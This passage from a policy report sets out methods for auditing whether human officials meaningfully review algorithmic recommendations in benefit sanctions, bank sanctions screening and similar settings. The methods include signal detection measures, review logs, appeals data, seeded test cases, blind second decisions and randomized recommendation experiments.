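The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the two measures belong together, using a memory-test example that also applies to penalties. Suppose one official catches 84% of wrong recommendations and rejects 16% of correct ones, while another catches 98% but rejects 50% of correct ones. Both have a *d′* of about 2, so they are about equally able to tell wrong recommendations from correct ones, but the second rejects more readily. Averaging each official's success on wrong and correct recommendations gives 84% and 74%, which makes the first seem more able.

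The distinction affects which remedy will help. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer can notice a problem only if the relevant information is available and she detects it and interprets it correctly. Better records or training may therefore raise *d′*, while making rejection less work mainly lowers the threshold. When participants in Beck and colleagues' study had to do more to reject a figure, they rejected fewer wrong figures and fewer correct ones, which looks like a change in threshold.

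Reviewers can have a high *d′* and still miss many wrong penalties. Officials with the same *d′* as Office A but a higher threshold for rejecting penalties might catch only half of the wrong ones, while rejecting fewer than one of the 950 correct ones. Auditors should report both rates alongside *d′*.

AI recommendations can change how much evidence a reviewer requires without changing her accuracy. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, some could explore evidence without a recommendation, and others had no help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to conclude that the theme was present. Judging word sets is very different from reviewing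 benefit files, but if officials responded in the same way, they would accept accusations on weaker evidence, and an accuracy score might not reveal it.

Some change in the evidence threshold is also sensible. In the mathematical model in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who makes the best use of a warning system requires less evidence after a warning and more when there is no warning. The change is a fault when it is larger than the system's accuracy justifies, so an auditor must know that accuracy to judge it.

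A high *d′* also doesn't prove that the reviewer used the file. If her screen displays the software's confidence, she might reject every low-confidence recommendation without reading the file and still catch many errors. An auditor can check this by grouping recommendations with similar confidence and calculating *d′* for each group. If it falls to nearly zero in every group, the reviewer was probably adding little judgement of her own.

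### Time, opened files and differences between reviewers

Review times can show that an official did not judge a case independently. If a claimant's file takes two minutes to read and an official confirms the penalty after eight seconds, she did not read it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, which should exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. The median can look acceptable even when a large minority of decisions are very fast, so the auditor should examine those separately.

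Longer review times are much weaker evidence of independent judgement. Benk and Miller's participants who explored evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation, yet they were not significantly more accurate. An official may leave a file open while answering the phone, and staff who know that managers watch for fast decisions can leave files open deliberately. Managers can also push times down, for example through the productivity targets Gaube and colleagues mention, which reward quick acceptance of AI outputs.

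A log of opened documents is better evidence of what the reviewer could have considered. If she never opened the claimant's explanation, and no summary contained it, she can't have weighed it. But she could open a document without reading it, and anyone who knows about the log can click through every page. The most useful entry shows whether she opened the decisive document before she decided.

Averages across all cases can hide poor review of one type of recommendation. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, which reports on recruitment, a hiring manager was trained to review every candidate, but he concentrated on those the software had marked green and only glanced at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the rejections of the red candidates as solely automated decisions. A log of all his work would still show many opened files, so an auditor needs to count opened files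 separately for each type of recommendation. For sanctions, the two groups are the people the system recommended penalising and those it recommended leaving alone.

Comparing officials' override rates helps if the office assigns cases at random, since a specialist who gets the difficult cases should have a different rate. If two officials each review 500 similar cases and one overrides 2% of the system's recommendations while the other overrides 10%, the gap suggests that the outcome depends on who reviews the case, though it doesn't show which official is right. In smaller samples, a gap may be due to chance. An official with a true override rate of 5% could easily reject between one and ten recommendations in a batch of 100.

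Similar rates across officials are weak evidence of independent judgement, because ten officials who approve everything would also have the same rate. If the office publishes everyone's rates, staff can also move towards the average without reading cases more carefully. The comparison is most useful for finding someone whose work needs a closer look. The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, asks organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again, for example if there is "one rogue human reviewer".

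### Written reasons

A good written reason gives an auditor something to check. If an official writes "The employer reported the April wages in May, and the payslip of 30 April confirms this", the auditor can look for the payslip. "I have considered the evidence and agree" could appear in any file and gives the auditor no such detail to check. A reason is even stronger evidence of independent judgement if it relies on a fact that the software's summary left out, because the official must have found that fact somewhere else.

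Repeated wording in a reviewer's reasons is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove carelessness. A bank's reviewer who clears a hundred alerts because the dates of birth differ may honestly write the same sentence each time. An auditor can compare each reason with the software's text and the reviewer's earlier reasons, then check whether any copied sentence is true of the case.

Specific detail in a written reason is much weaker evidence of independent judgement now that language models can supply it. Given a case file, a model can write a fluent reason for either decision and cite the right payslip, whether or not the official has seen that payslip. An office that lets staff use such tools should record which words the tool wrote and what the official changed. Even then, an unchanged draft may mean that the official checked it and found it correct.

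A recorded reason is weaker evidence of independent judgement if the official came up with it after making the decision. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that audits may rely on justifications devised after the fact, since an organisation can defend almost any oversight arrangement as the best possible one. Similarly, an official who accepts a recommendation first and explains it afterwards will probably find facts that support it.

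If an official records a provisional view before the system's recommendation appears, an auditor can see whether she changed her mind. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often people disagree with the machine. A change of mind may be reasonable, but it is suspicious if an official abandons her view almost every time the recommendation differs from it, without mentioning anything new. Staff can defeat this check by entering a guess as their provisional view.

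*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the reviewer agreed with the system, to check for rubber-stamping. An auditor would find this difficult with the Home Office's immigration tool, because Privacy International found that officials do not have to explain why they accept its recommendations.

### What appeals reveal about the right answer

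To calculate a catch rate, an auditor needs to know the correct decision in each case. Appeals may supply some of these answers because a tribunal has examined the case independently, but their results are hard to interpret. JUSTICE and AJC's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* reports that between August 2015 and January 2019, UK tribunals overturned 82% of appealed sanctions in one part of the Universal Credit system. That figure doesn't isolate cases in which officials reviewed a software recommendation.

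An 82% success rate on appeal also doesn't mean that 82% of all sanctions were wrong. Suppose an office imposes 1,000 penalties and 50 people appeal, of whom 41 (82%) win. Even if all those rulings are correct, the office might have imposed 100 wrong penalties, of which 41% were appealed, or 600, of which about 7% were appealed.

Few people appeal. Public Law Project (2020), a legal charity, suggests that many claimants with strong cases accept their sanctions because they don't know how to challenge them or because the sanction may be over before the appeal. *Benefit Sanctions* (Selman, 2022) draws on interviews with claimants, advisers and support workers, who described a complex system in which challenging a sanction felt futile. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* also points out that people may stay silent because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences.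 A low number of appeals is therefore weak evidence that an office decides well.

Help affects which claimants challenge their sanctions and how often they succeed. When researchers and a law centre helped claimants with their challenges, 39% succeeded when the department reconsidered the decision, and 86% of those who went on to appeal won, according to Benefits and Work's *Claimants treated more harshly than criminals, report finds*. Left Foot Forward's *Universal credit sanctions under scrutiny in new report* (2025) gives the appeal figure as 89%. These claimants were taking part in a study, so their results may not be typical.

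The department's own reconsiderations are a poor substitute for an independent decision. Vincent Miller reports figures published in 2018 showing that 72% of reconsiderations still ended in a sanction, whereas tribunals upheld only 19% of the sanctions that reached them. Staff reconsidering a case may share the first official's assumptions. But the percentages cover different groups of cases, and claimants may bring new evidence to a tribunal, so an official who judged the available file well can still lose on appeal.

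Appeals also can't supply the false override rate, because a claimant has no reason to appeal when an official wrongly rejects their penalty. Banks have even less evidence, because hardly anyone reopens a cleared alert. If an agency's statistics count only the cases that a tribunal decides, the agency can also improve its apparent record by conceding weak cases just before the hearing.

Appeals are most useful for finding faults that affect many people. If five claimants win because their employers reported wages in the wrong month, the agency should search for others in the same position and check what its officials wrote in those cases.

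A software fault can be a better guide than appeals to which recommendations were wrong, as it was for De-Arteaga and colleagues in Allegheny County. Whenever a benefits office repairs a fault, it could run the corrected software on the old inputs, identify the recommendations that change, and count how many of the wrong ones its officials had rejected. This tests real decisions that staff made without knowing about the fault. But it covers only errors that someone has since discovered, and undiscovered errors may be harder to spot.

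### Deciding a random sample again

A more general method is to have a second person decide a sample of cases again. This person should work from the original records, without seeing the software's recommendation or the first official's decision. The sample must include cases where the official accepted the recommendation, because the errors the official missed are among them.

Suppose an auditor takes all 50 rejected recommendations from Office A and a random 200 of the 950 that it accepted. If the second decisions are correct, the auditor will confirm 40 of the rejections and find about two wrong penalties among the 200 acceptances. Each sampled acceptance represents 4.75 acceptances, so the auditor estimates about ten missed errors in all and a catch rate of 40 / (40 + 10), or 80%. In Office B, the auditor would confirm two or three rejections and find about ten wrong penalties among the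 200 acceptances, a catch rate of about 5%.

This is enough to tell the two offices apart, but the estimate for Office A is rough. By chance, the 200 acceptances could contain from none to five of its missed errors, so the estimated catch rate could be anywhere from 63% to 100%. At half an hour per case, the 250 decisions would take one person three to four weeks.

High agreement between the first and second decisions can also arise by chance. Two officials who each accept 95% of recommendations at random will agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of cases. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If *p* is the observed agreement and *q* the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*p* − *q*) / (1 − *q*). With these acceptance rates, agreement on 90.5% of cases would give a kappa of 0, while agreement on 98% would give 0.79.

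Agreement well above chance shows that the outcome depends partly on what is in the file, not only on who handles it, but it doesn't show that the outcome is right. Two officials applying Robodebt's averaging rule would have agreed on every false debt. People who share training, guidance or an incomplete file can all make the same mistake. Including a benefits lawyer or a former tribunal member among the second reviewers would make a shared misunderstanding of the law easier to find. Letting the reviewers contact some claimants would reveal facts missing from the records.

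Careful people sometimes disagree because there is no single right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. The system's supplier may define this as unfair, but it is unclear whether the person overseeing the system must accept that definition. If she lets the result stand, it is hard to tell whether automation bias influenced her or she holds a different view of fairness.

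The same difficulty arises when the law lets an official decide whether a third missed appointment justifies cancelling someone's benefit. Two officials could lawfully reach different conclusions. An auditor should count a decision as an error only if it falls outside the range the law permits. For the other decisions, the auditor should check whether the official considered the relevant facts.

The auditor can still compare decisions with the software's recommendations in these cases. If officials accept 99% of the recommendations, while reviewers who decide the same cases without seeing the recommendations agree with the software in 90%, the recommendations may be influencing the officials. The difference may also arise because the reviewers had more time, so the auditor should give some of them the same time limit as the officials.

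### What a minimum case record should hold

The ICO's *Human review* asks organisations to log every override with its reason, the actions that reviewers take to challenge a decision, and what they considered. For the checks described here, a record should let another person reconstruct what the reviewer saw and decide the case again. It needs at least:

- **The recommendation:** its wording and any score or confidence level shown, the version of the software, and the data it used.
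- **The evidence:** the original documents as they stood at the time, any summary the reviewer saw, and which documents she opened and when.
- **The decision:** who made it, how the case reached her, when she opened and closed it, any provisional view, and whether she accepted the recommendation.
- **The reason:** the fact that settled the case and the document containing it, for acceptances as well as rejections, with any machine-written text marked.
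- **The outcome:** what took effect and when, followed by any complaint, appeal, correction or second decision and the reason for it.

When a bank clears an alert because the dates of birth differ, it can fill in most of this automatically, and the reviewer only needs to add a line. A contested benefit penalty should have a fuller explanation. If an AI agent prepares the case, the record should also include the searches it ran and the documents it retrieved but left out of its summary.

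Blank fields are also informative, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes auditing records for them. The office also needs to protect the log from later changes and keep it long enough to use. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping a system's logs may be too short, since Benefits and Work notes that appeals take many months to conclude.

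## Tests that use known errors and altered recommendations

Case records seldom show which recommendations were wrong, so an office that wants to know how often its reviewers catch errors can plant cases whose correct answers it knows. It can also vary the content of a recommendation, or when reviewers see it, and check whether their decisions change. The second method partly works even when nobody knows the right answer.

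### Seeded cases with a wrong recommendation

A seeded case is a test case with a known right answer that a tester places among a reviewer's ordinary work. In a benefits office, the test has five steps:

1. The tester builds a file from closed cases, changes the names and agrees the right answer with a benefits lawyer.
2. The tester attaches a wrong recommendation, such as a penalty for a claimant whose payslip shows that she declared everything.
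3. The file enters an official's queue with the same layout and deadline as the rest.
4. The official decides, and the software stops the case before it sends a letter or changes a payment.
5. The tester counts how many wrong recommendations the official rejected.

The tester also needs seeded cases with correct recommendations, to measure the false override rate.

A test with 30 wrong recommendations is too small to certify an individual official. Suppose an official rejects 18 of the 30, a catch rate of 60%. The 95% interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that score, runs from about 42% to 75%. An official whose true catch rate is 50% would still reject 18 or more about 18% of the time, and one whose true rate is 70% would reject 18 or fewer about 16% of the time.

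A test with seeded errors can give a useful estimate of a team's detection rate. If ten officials each see 30 seeded errors and together catch 180 of the 300, the interval for that rate narrows to between 54% and 65%. The interval would be somewhat wider if they all saw the same 30 files, because one unusually easy file would raise everybody's score.

The result also depends on which errors the tester plants. Workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught most mistyped digits but missed most misapplied rules. An office should therefore report a separate detection rate for each kind of error, and plant errors in roughly the same proportions as its software makes them.

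### Threat images in airport baggage

Airports have long used seeded cases. Their X-ray machines use threat image projection, which inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a real passenger's bag. Airports usually do this to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, she inspects the bag again without it. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose scores fall below a threshold.

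*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest published analysis, covering 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Its main question was how many images it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, as long as the images were hard enough that screeners missed at least a tenth of them.

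Test specialists regard a reliability of 0.7 as enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a score has consequences for the person tested, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. By a standard formula, if a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 therefore takes nearly four times as many images, or about 390.

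The number of images needed for a reliable score grew during the study. Screeners found more of the images over time, and their scores bunched near the top. By the last six months, a reliability of 0.9 would have required 728 images per screener, more than any of them saw. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had come to recognize the images.

The airport also ran covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners found 79% of the items in these people's baggage. A screener whose score on inserted images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But screeners found inserted images more often than real items, so a score of 90% does not mean that a screener would find 90% of real bombs.

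Part of the gap may come from images that look fake. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), 83 screeners examined 600 projected threat images. About one in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, and this poor alignment made the threat easier to spot. Removing the badly aligned images would have raised the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

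Flaws were much more common when the system projected a threat onto loose items in a tray than into a packed bag. In a benefits office, the equivalent flaw would be a seeded file that is too tidy, with three documents when a real file has thirty. Building each test from a real closed file avoids most of these flaws. The tester should retire a seeded file once nearly everyone catches its error.

### How the frequency of errors changes detection

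People miss more targets when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as finding weapons in X-ray images or tumours in scans. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (a higher *c* in signal detection theory), but their ability to distinguish targets from harmless items (*d′*) did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high. The direction was very consistent, though, and both professionals and novices showed the effect.

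Planting known targets makes targets less rare, which may help reviewers detect the real ones. In four experiments, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for letters on a screen and mixed extra trials with known targets into the task. In the last experiment, the students' detection of the real targets rose from 69% to 74%. Most of the gain was for the letter that appeared often among the planted targets (from 70.5% to 78.9%). Detection of the rarely planted letter did not clearly improve overall. If the same holds for names, a bank that plants only spelling variants may help its reviewers catch spelling variants but do little to help them catch missing middle names.

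Greater alertness can also increase false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared two ways of using the same effort on simulated scans: having two people read every image independently, or having one person read each image with many known targets mixed in. In the more realistic of its two experiments, planting targets raised both correct detections and false alarms, with no convincing gain in readers' ability to tell targets from non-targets. The groups were small, but a benefits office that starts planting known errors should still expect its officials to reject more correct penalties as well as more wrong ones.

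Feedback can strengthen or weaken the effect of rarity. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people after every trial whether they were right made the effect worse, probably because they were repeatedly told that there had been nothing to find. Becker and colleagues gave feedback only on planted targets, which reminds people that targets exist, and they recommend this approach. In a study of matching unfamiliar faces, a task similar to checking a customer's identity, rarity had no such effect unless participants received feedback. Bank reviewers seldom get feedback on ordinary alerts, so the effect on them may be weaker than in the average laboratory study.

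A seeded test therefore changes the performance it measures. In the earlier banking example, a week's 10,000 alerts contain about 49 true matches, and adding 100 seeded ones roughly triples that number. If the bank seeds alerts for a month, reports the catch rate and then stops seeding, its reviewers may catch a smaller share of true matches afterwards. Airports avoid this problem by never switching the system off, so screeners always work under test conditions.

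### A second reviewer who never sees the recommendation

Having a second person decide old cases again can reveal errors that the first official missed. To measure how the recommendation affects decisions, the office has to pick undecided files at random and send each to two officials. Both get the same records and time limit, but only one sees the recommendation, and neither knows what the other decided. If they disagree, a third person settles the case before any penalty takes effect.

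The tester then compares how often each group reached the recommended outcome. Officials sometimes disagree even without a recommendation, so some files should go to two officials who both work without it. Suppose these pairs disagree on 8% of files. If pairs in which only one official saw the recommendation disagree on 9%, the recommendation probably made little difference, but if they disagree on 20%, it probably mattered a good deal.

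Shared mistakes are the method's main weakness. Chen and Howe cite earlier work in which one searcher tended to miss the same targets as the other.

Hiding the recommendation may also fail to hide the software's assessment. If only flagged claims reach an official, the official can tell that every claim they receive was flagged. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) addresses this in its checks on advances, early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. According to DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an entry in the public register of algorithmic tools, a machine-learned model sends risky requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The employee sees no risk rating, does not know that a model made the referral, and also receives requests from a control group.

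DWP can also use the arrangement to compare the model with random selection. In 2024–25, the model was about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk, judging by what staff decided about each group. But DWP does not report how often staff decided wrongly, and if they share a bias with the model, the comparison will make both look more accurate than they are.

Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes a similar design in a tool for investigating benefit fraud. Caseworkers see no score and get a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases. Foxglove, a campaign group, had been preparing a legal challenge but concluded that it could not show that the algorithm decided anyone's claim. Its account is therefore more persuasive than a department's own assurance, though it relies heavily on what DWP told the group.

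If an office permanently hid recommendations from everyone, there would be no influence left to measure, but the office would also lose any benefit from good advice. In the Colorado child-protection trial, for example, children were injured less often when social workers could see the score.

### A first decision before the recommendation appears

In the third test, the official reads the file, enters a decision and rates her confidence from 1 to 5 before the software shows its recommendation. She then makes a final decision, and the log keeps both decisions.

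Suppose an official decides 300 files in this way and her first decision differs from the software's recommendation in 60. If the right answers are known, those 60 files fall into four groups, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names.

| | She keeps her decision | She changes it |
|---|---|---|
| She was right, the software wrong (20 files) | 12 (correct self-reliance) | 8 (over-reliance) |
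| She was wrong, the software right (40 files) | 10 (incorrect self-reliance) | 30 (correct AI reliance) |

When she and the software disagreed, she gave way in 75% of the files where the software was right and in 40% of those where it was wrong. The recommendations corrected 30 of her decisions and spoiled 8. She can therefore tell good advice from bad to some extent. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as making this distinction and acting on it. The tester learns nothing about reliance from the other 240 files, because the official and the software agreed from the start. They will agree on most files whenever the software is accurate and the official is competent.

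Her confidence ratings help to show whether she is learning from the software or deferring to it. An official who abandons firm conclusions as readily as guesses is deferring. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) looked at 206 answers in which 27 participants had first disagreed with an AI. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds that they would adopt the AI's answer by about 42%. This is the pattern one would hope for, though the analysis was exploratory and the group small.

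Agudo and colleagues found that people are harder to mislead when they write down their own decision before seeing the recommendation. Because the test has officials do this, it would overstate how well they resist wrong recommendations in an office that normally shows the recommendation first. The result would reflect how those officials actually work only if the office adopted the new order permanently.

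### Changing the recommendation and nothing else

The fourth test directly measures how much the recommendation influences officials' decisions. The tester takes closed files and removes the original outcome, along with any wording that gives the recommendation away. For each file, the tester randomly selects whether the official sees a recommendation of "sanction" or "no sanction". Everything else in the file stays the same, and no official sees the same file twice.

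Suppose officials decide 200 files. They choose a sanction in 78 of the 100 that carry the recommendation "sanction" and in 30 of the 100 that carry "no sanction". The influence of the recommendation is the difference between the two shares:

*I* = 78/100 − 30/100 = 0.48

To get the 95% interval, the tester adds the variances of the two shares, takes the square root and multiplies by 1.96:

1.96 × √(0.78 × 0.22/100 + 0.30 × 0.70/100) ≈ 0.12

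So the true influence probably lies between about 0.36 and 0.60. If nobody does the opposite of what the software recommends just to oppose it, the figures mean that of every 100 files, 30 would end in a sanction and 22 would not, whatever the software recommended. The outcome of the other 48 would follow the recommendation.

Halving the width of the interval requires four times as many files. The office would need nearly 1,200 files to estimate the influence to within five percentage points.

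An influence of 0.48 can be reasonable. When a file leaves real doubt, a sensible official gives weight to a recommendation from a system that is usually right. An influence of zero would mean that the recommendations weren't helping officials decide. But officials should not let a recommendation override clear facts. To check for this, the tester needs to know which files are clear. One way is to have three experienced people decide each file without a recommendation, and count it as clear if they all agree.

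Two offices can have the same overall influence for different reasons. In this example, half of the 200 files are clear, so each share is out of 50.

| | Clear files: sanctions when shown "sanction" / "no sanction" | Influence | Doubtful files: sanctions when shown "sanction" / "no sanction" | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First office | 30 / 27 | 0.06 | 48 / 3 | 0.90 |
| Second office | 39 / 15 | 0.48 | 39 / 15 | 0.48 |

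Officials in the first office decide clear cases from the file and leave doubtful ones almost entirely to the software. That may be reasonable if the software is good at doubtful cases and the question is factual. It is much less reasonable if Parliament gave officials discretion so that a person would weigh the circumstances. Officials in the second office follow the software in about half of the cases where the file already settles the answer, which is very hard to defend.

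With 50 files in each group, the intervals are wide. The first office's influence of 0.06 in clear cases could be anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.25, so a test that separates clear from doubtful files needs more files.

The method can also fail if officials guess that they are being tested, as they may when the software recommends a penalty and the file plainly contains no breach. They may also take less care with closed files, because their answers have no consequences for anyone.

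### The admissions experiment

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a large field experiment that varied a model's score on real cases. It took place at a highly selective American university that received 19,545 applications in its 2022 regular admissions round. Many applicants no longer submitted test scores, so the university wanted a model to help admissions officers direct their attention. The model estimated each applicant's chance of admission from past decisions and displayed it as a score from 1 to 10.

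Because it would have been unethical to deliberately show officers a worse score than an applicant deserved, Lee and colleagues built two models of the same type, training one on a single year's applicants and the other on two years' applicants. The models were about equally accurate overall but gave different scores to 73% of applicants, with an average gap of about one and a half points across the whole pool. For each applicant, officers saw one model's score, chosen at random with equal probability, and didn't know which model it came from. Nobody received a score from a model known to be inferior, but among the 14,305 applicants on whom the models disagreed, about half received the higher score and half the lower one by chance.

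The university admitted about 4.4% of applicants whose officers saw the higher score and 4.0% of those whose officers saw the lower one. The estimated influence was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true influence could easily be zero.

Larger gaps between the two scores did not produce steadily larger effects. The paper's breakdown by gap gives the effect the wrong sign where the first model gave the higher score, as the admission rates beside it show. With the signs corrected, the higher score was associated with admission rates about two percentage points higher when the gap was three, little different when it was four, and about four percentage points lower when it was five. Real influence would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Lee and colleagues also looked separately at applicants whom at least one model had given a 9 or 10, who had a better chance of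 admission, and found no consistent effect there either.

An ordinary audit of the records would have suggested the opposite, that the scores influenced officers, because admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score. But the models had learned to predict what admissions officers do, so high scores would have gone with admission even if no officer had ever looked at them. Only random variation could distinguish influence from accurate prediction.

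The result is somewhat reassuring because the interval excludes effects much larger than one percentage point. But with an admission rate of about 4%, a one-point effect would still raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. The experiment also can't show whether officers ignored the score or used it and discounted small differences. Lee and colleagues note that a lack of influence does not prove that officers were overseeing the model.

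The result also doesn't show that benefits officials would resist a recommendation as well as the officers did. The officers were experienced, had reference letters and school counsellors' reports that the models lacked, and saw a rough guide that the university did not use as a cut-off. A label reading "sanction", on a screen with a two-minute limit, puts much more pressure on an official to agree. The method can still be used for sanction decisions. It needs no agreed right answer, so it suits decisions on which reasonable people differ.

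### Keeping tests away from real people

No real person should be sanctioned because of a test. Testers should therefore not attach a false recommendation to a live benefits file, even if they intend to reverse the penalty the next day, because the letter may already have gone out. They should not attach a false clearance to a live bank alert either, since a payment that reaches a designated person breaks the law whatever the bank's reason. They should use altered recommendations only on closed or invented files, in software that cannot send letters, change payments or report to the authorities.

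The admissions design comes closest to an exception. A benefits office with two equally accurate fraud models could show officials one score or the other at random, as the university did. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the design had a real consequence for applicants whose less favourable score was shown. Losing rent money is a more urgent harm than losing a place at a selective university, and the state imposes it. An office should use this design on live cases only if someone who has seen neither score confirms each penalty before it takes effect.

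When a test on a closed file shows that a real penalty was wrong, the office has to correct the penalty for the person concerned as well as record the error.

Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. Airport screeners know that the system monitors them, and Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets because a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. The ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information, as one way to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful. The ICO also expects a written test plan that states the sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance. Writing the plan first stops an office from choosing a target after it has seen the score.

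Tests take time away from real cases. If 100 of a bank's 10,000 weekly alerts are tests and each alert takes two minutes to review, its team spends about 3.3 hours a week on tests, or 1% of its review time. That is a small burden for a bank. But a complicated benefits file may take an hour, so testing may make a claimant wait longer for a decision.

### Attention and discretion

A seeded case must have one right answer, so it can test whether an official notices a payslip but not whether she would be right to show mercy. An official at Services Australia could have caught every planted factual error without ever considering whether it was fair to cancel a payment.

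The office can test whether officials use their discretion by changing a fact in a file while keeping the recommendation the same. This test can reveal a problem even if no single decision is wrong. The office prepares two versions of a closed file, both with a recommendation that the claimant lose her benefit after a third missed appointment. In one version she has just left a violent partner, and in the other nothing explains her absence. Different officials decide each version. If sanctions are equally common in both, either the officials did not read the file or they thought the violence was irrelevant, and their written reasons should help to show which.

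This is also the most direct test of independent judgement as defined earlier, which requires decisions to respond to the facts when the recommendation stays the same. Like the other tests, it gives more evidence about a team than about one person, because each official sees only one version of each file.

### A protocol for a benefits office

The four tests make up for some of one another's weaknesses. Suppose an office has ten officials who each decide 50 files a week. A year's programme could look like this:

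1. **Every week**, each official receives one seeded file with a wrong recommendation, and every other week one with a correct recommendation. Together they make up about 3% of her work, within the range that airports use. After 30 weeks the team has decided 300 seeded errors, enough to put its catch rate within five or six percentage points. Officials learn the answer after each one.
2. **Throughout the year**, 200 live files chosen at random go to a second official who does not see the recommendation. A third person settles disagreements before any penalty takes effect.
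3. **On one file in ten**, also chosen at random, the official records a decision and her confidence before the recommendation appears.
4. **Once a year**, the officials decide 400 closed files with randomly assigned recommendations, half of them clear and half doubtful. Each half gives an interval about as wide as the one in the example above.
5. **In the same exercise**, they decide 100 pairs of files that differ in one fact relevant to discretion.

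The office should treat a low individual score as a reason to look at more of that person's cases. A low team score for one kind of error is stronger evidence of a problem, often unclear guidance or a badly designed screen. If officials do well on seeded files but the blind second decisions keep revealing errors they missed in live files, the officials have probably learned to recognise the tests.

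### A protocol for a bank's alert team

A bank has many more cases and much simpler ones, so it can rely mainly on seeding. For a team of ten that handles 10,000 alerts a week:

1. **Seed 1% of alerts permanently.** These are invented customers who match a list entry but carry a recommendation to clear. They should vary in the ways that real matches do, including other transliterations, missing middle names and reversed dates. Each reviewer gets ten a week and reaches 100 in ten weeks. If she catches 80 of them, the interval still runs from 71% to 87%, so she should see several hundred before the score affects her job.
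2. **Add invented customers who do not match** but carry a recommendation to freeze, so that the bank can also see how often its reviewers would freeze an innocent person's account.
3. **Test the agent's summaries separately.** Reviewers see the same invented customer with one of two summaries, chosen at random. One mentions a conflicting date of birth and the other leaves it out, while the original record contains it in both cases. If reviewers confirm the match much more often with the second summary, they are not reading the records.
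4. **Record a first decision only on difficult alerts**, such as the 5% that take 20 minutes each. On the rest it would use up too much of the two minutes.
5. **Send a random sample of cleared alerts to a second reviewer** who sees neither the recommendation nor the first decision.
6. **Run covert tests of the whole process** a few times a year. The tester enters an invented customer with a variant of a listed name in a separate copy of the account-opening system and follows the case from the first match to the freeze.

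The last step tests the software that should raise alerts. Seeded alerts cannot do this because they are placed directly in the queue, so they test only the reviewer. Seeding Bank of Scotland's sanctions queue would have revealed neither the software's failure nor the reviewer's, because no alert about the designated customer ever reached that queue.

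## Who verifies human control, and what follows from a failed test

A benefits office that runs all of these tests is still assessing itself. It chooses which errors to plant, decides what counts as a pass and can withhold a bad result. Someone outside the office must therefore be able to check the tests, and a bad result must have consequences.

### The possible verifiers

| Verifier | Powers | Access to cases | Incentives |
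|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | Can change or stop the system at once | Every case, including live ones | Wants the savings and a clean report |
| Hired auditor | Reports to the client and cannot order changes | Whatever the contract covers | Wants the client's next contract |
| Data protection authority | Can demand records, ban processing and impose fines | Any case it asks for, though it has time for few | Protects individuals, but across the whole economy |
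| Financial supervisor or sanctions authority | Can demand information from banks and fine them | Banks' screening systems and files | Worries mainly about missed matches |
| Ombudsman | Can investigate without a complaint and publish the findings, but only recommends | Public bodies' files and internal emails | Has no stake in the savings |
| Court | Can annul decisions and award damages | Only the cases that someone brings | Has no stake in the savings, but relies on the parties' evidence |

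The organisation is best placed to test its reviewers, because only it can put a seeded case in a live queue. But it may check the wrong things, as happened in Australia, where two agencies' quality assurance missed 985 unlawful cancellations. Hiring an auditor helps only if the auditor is careful. Deloitte, for example, had to replace its report on the Australian system because of faulty references.

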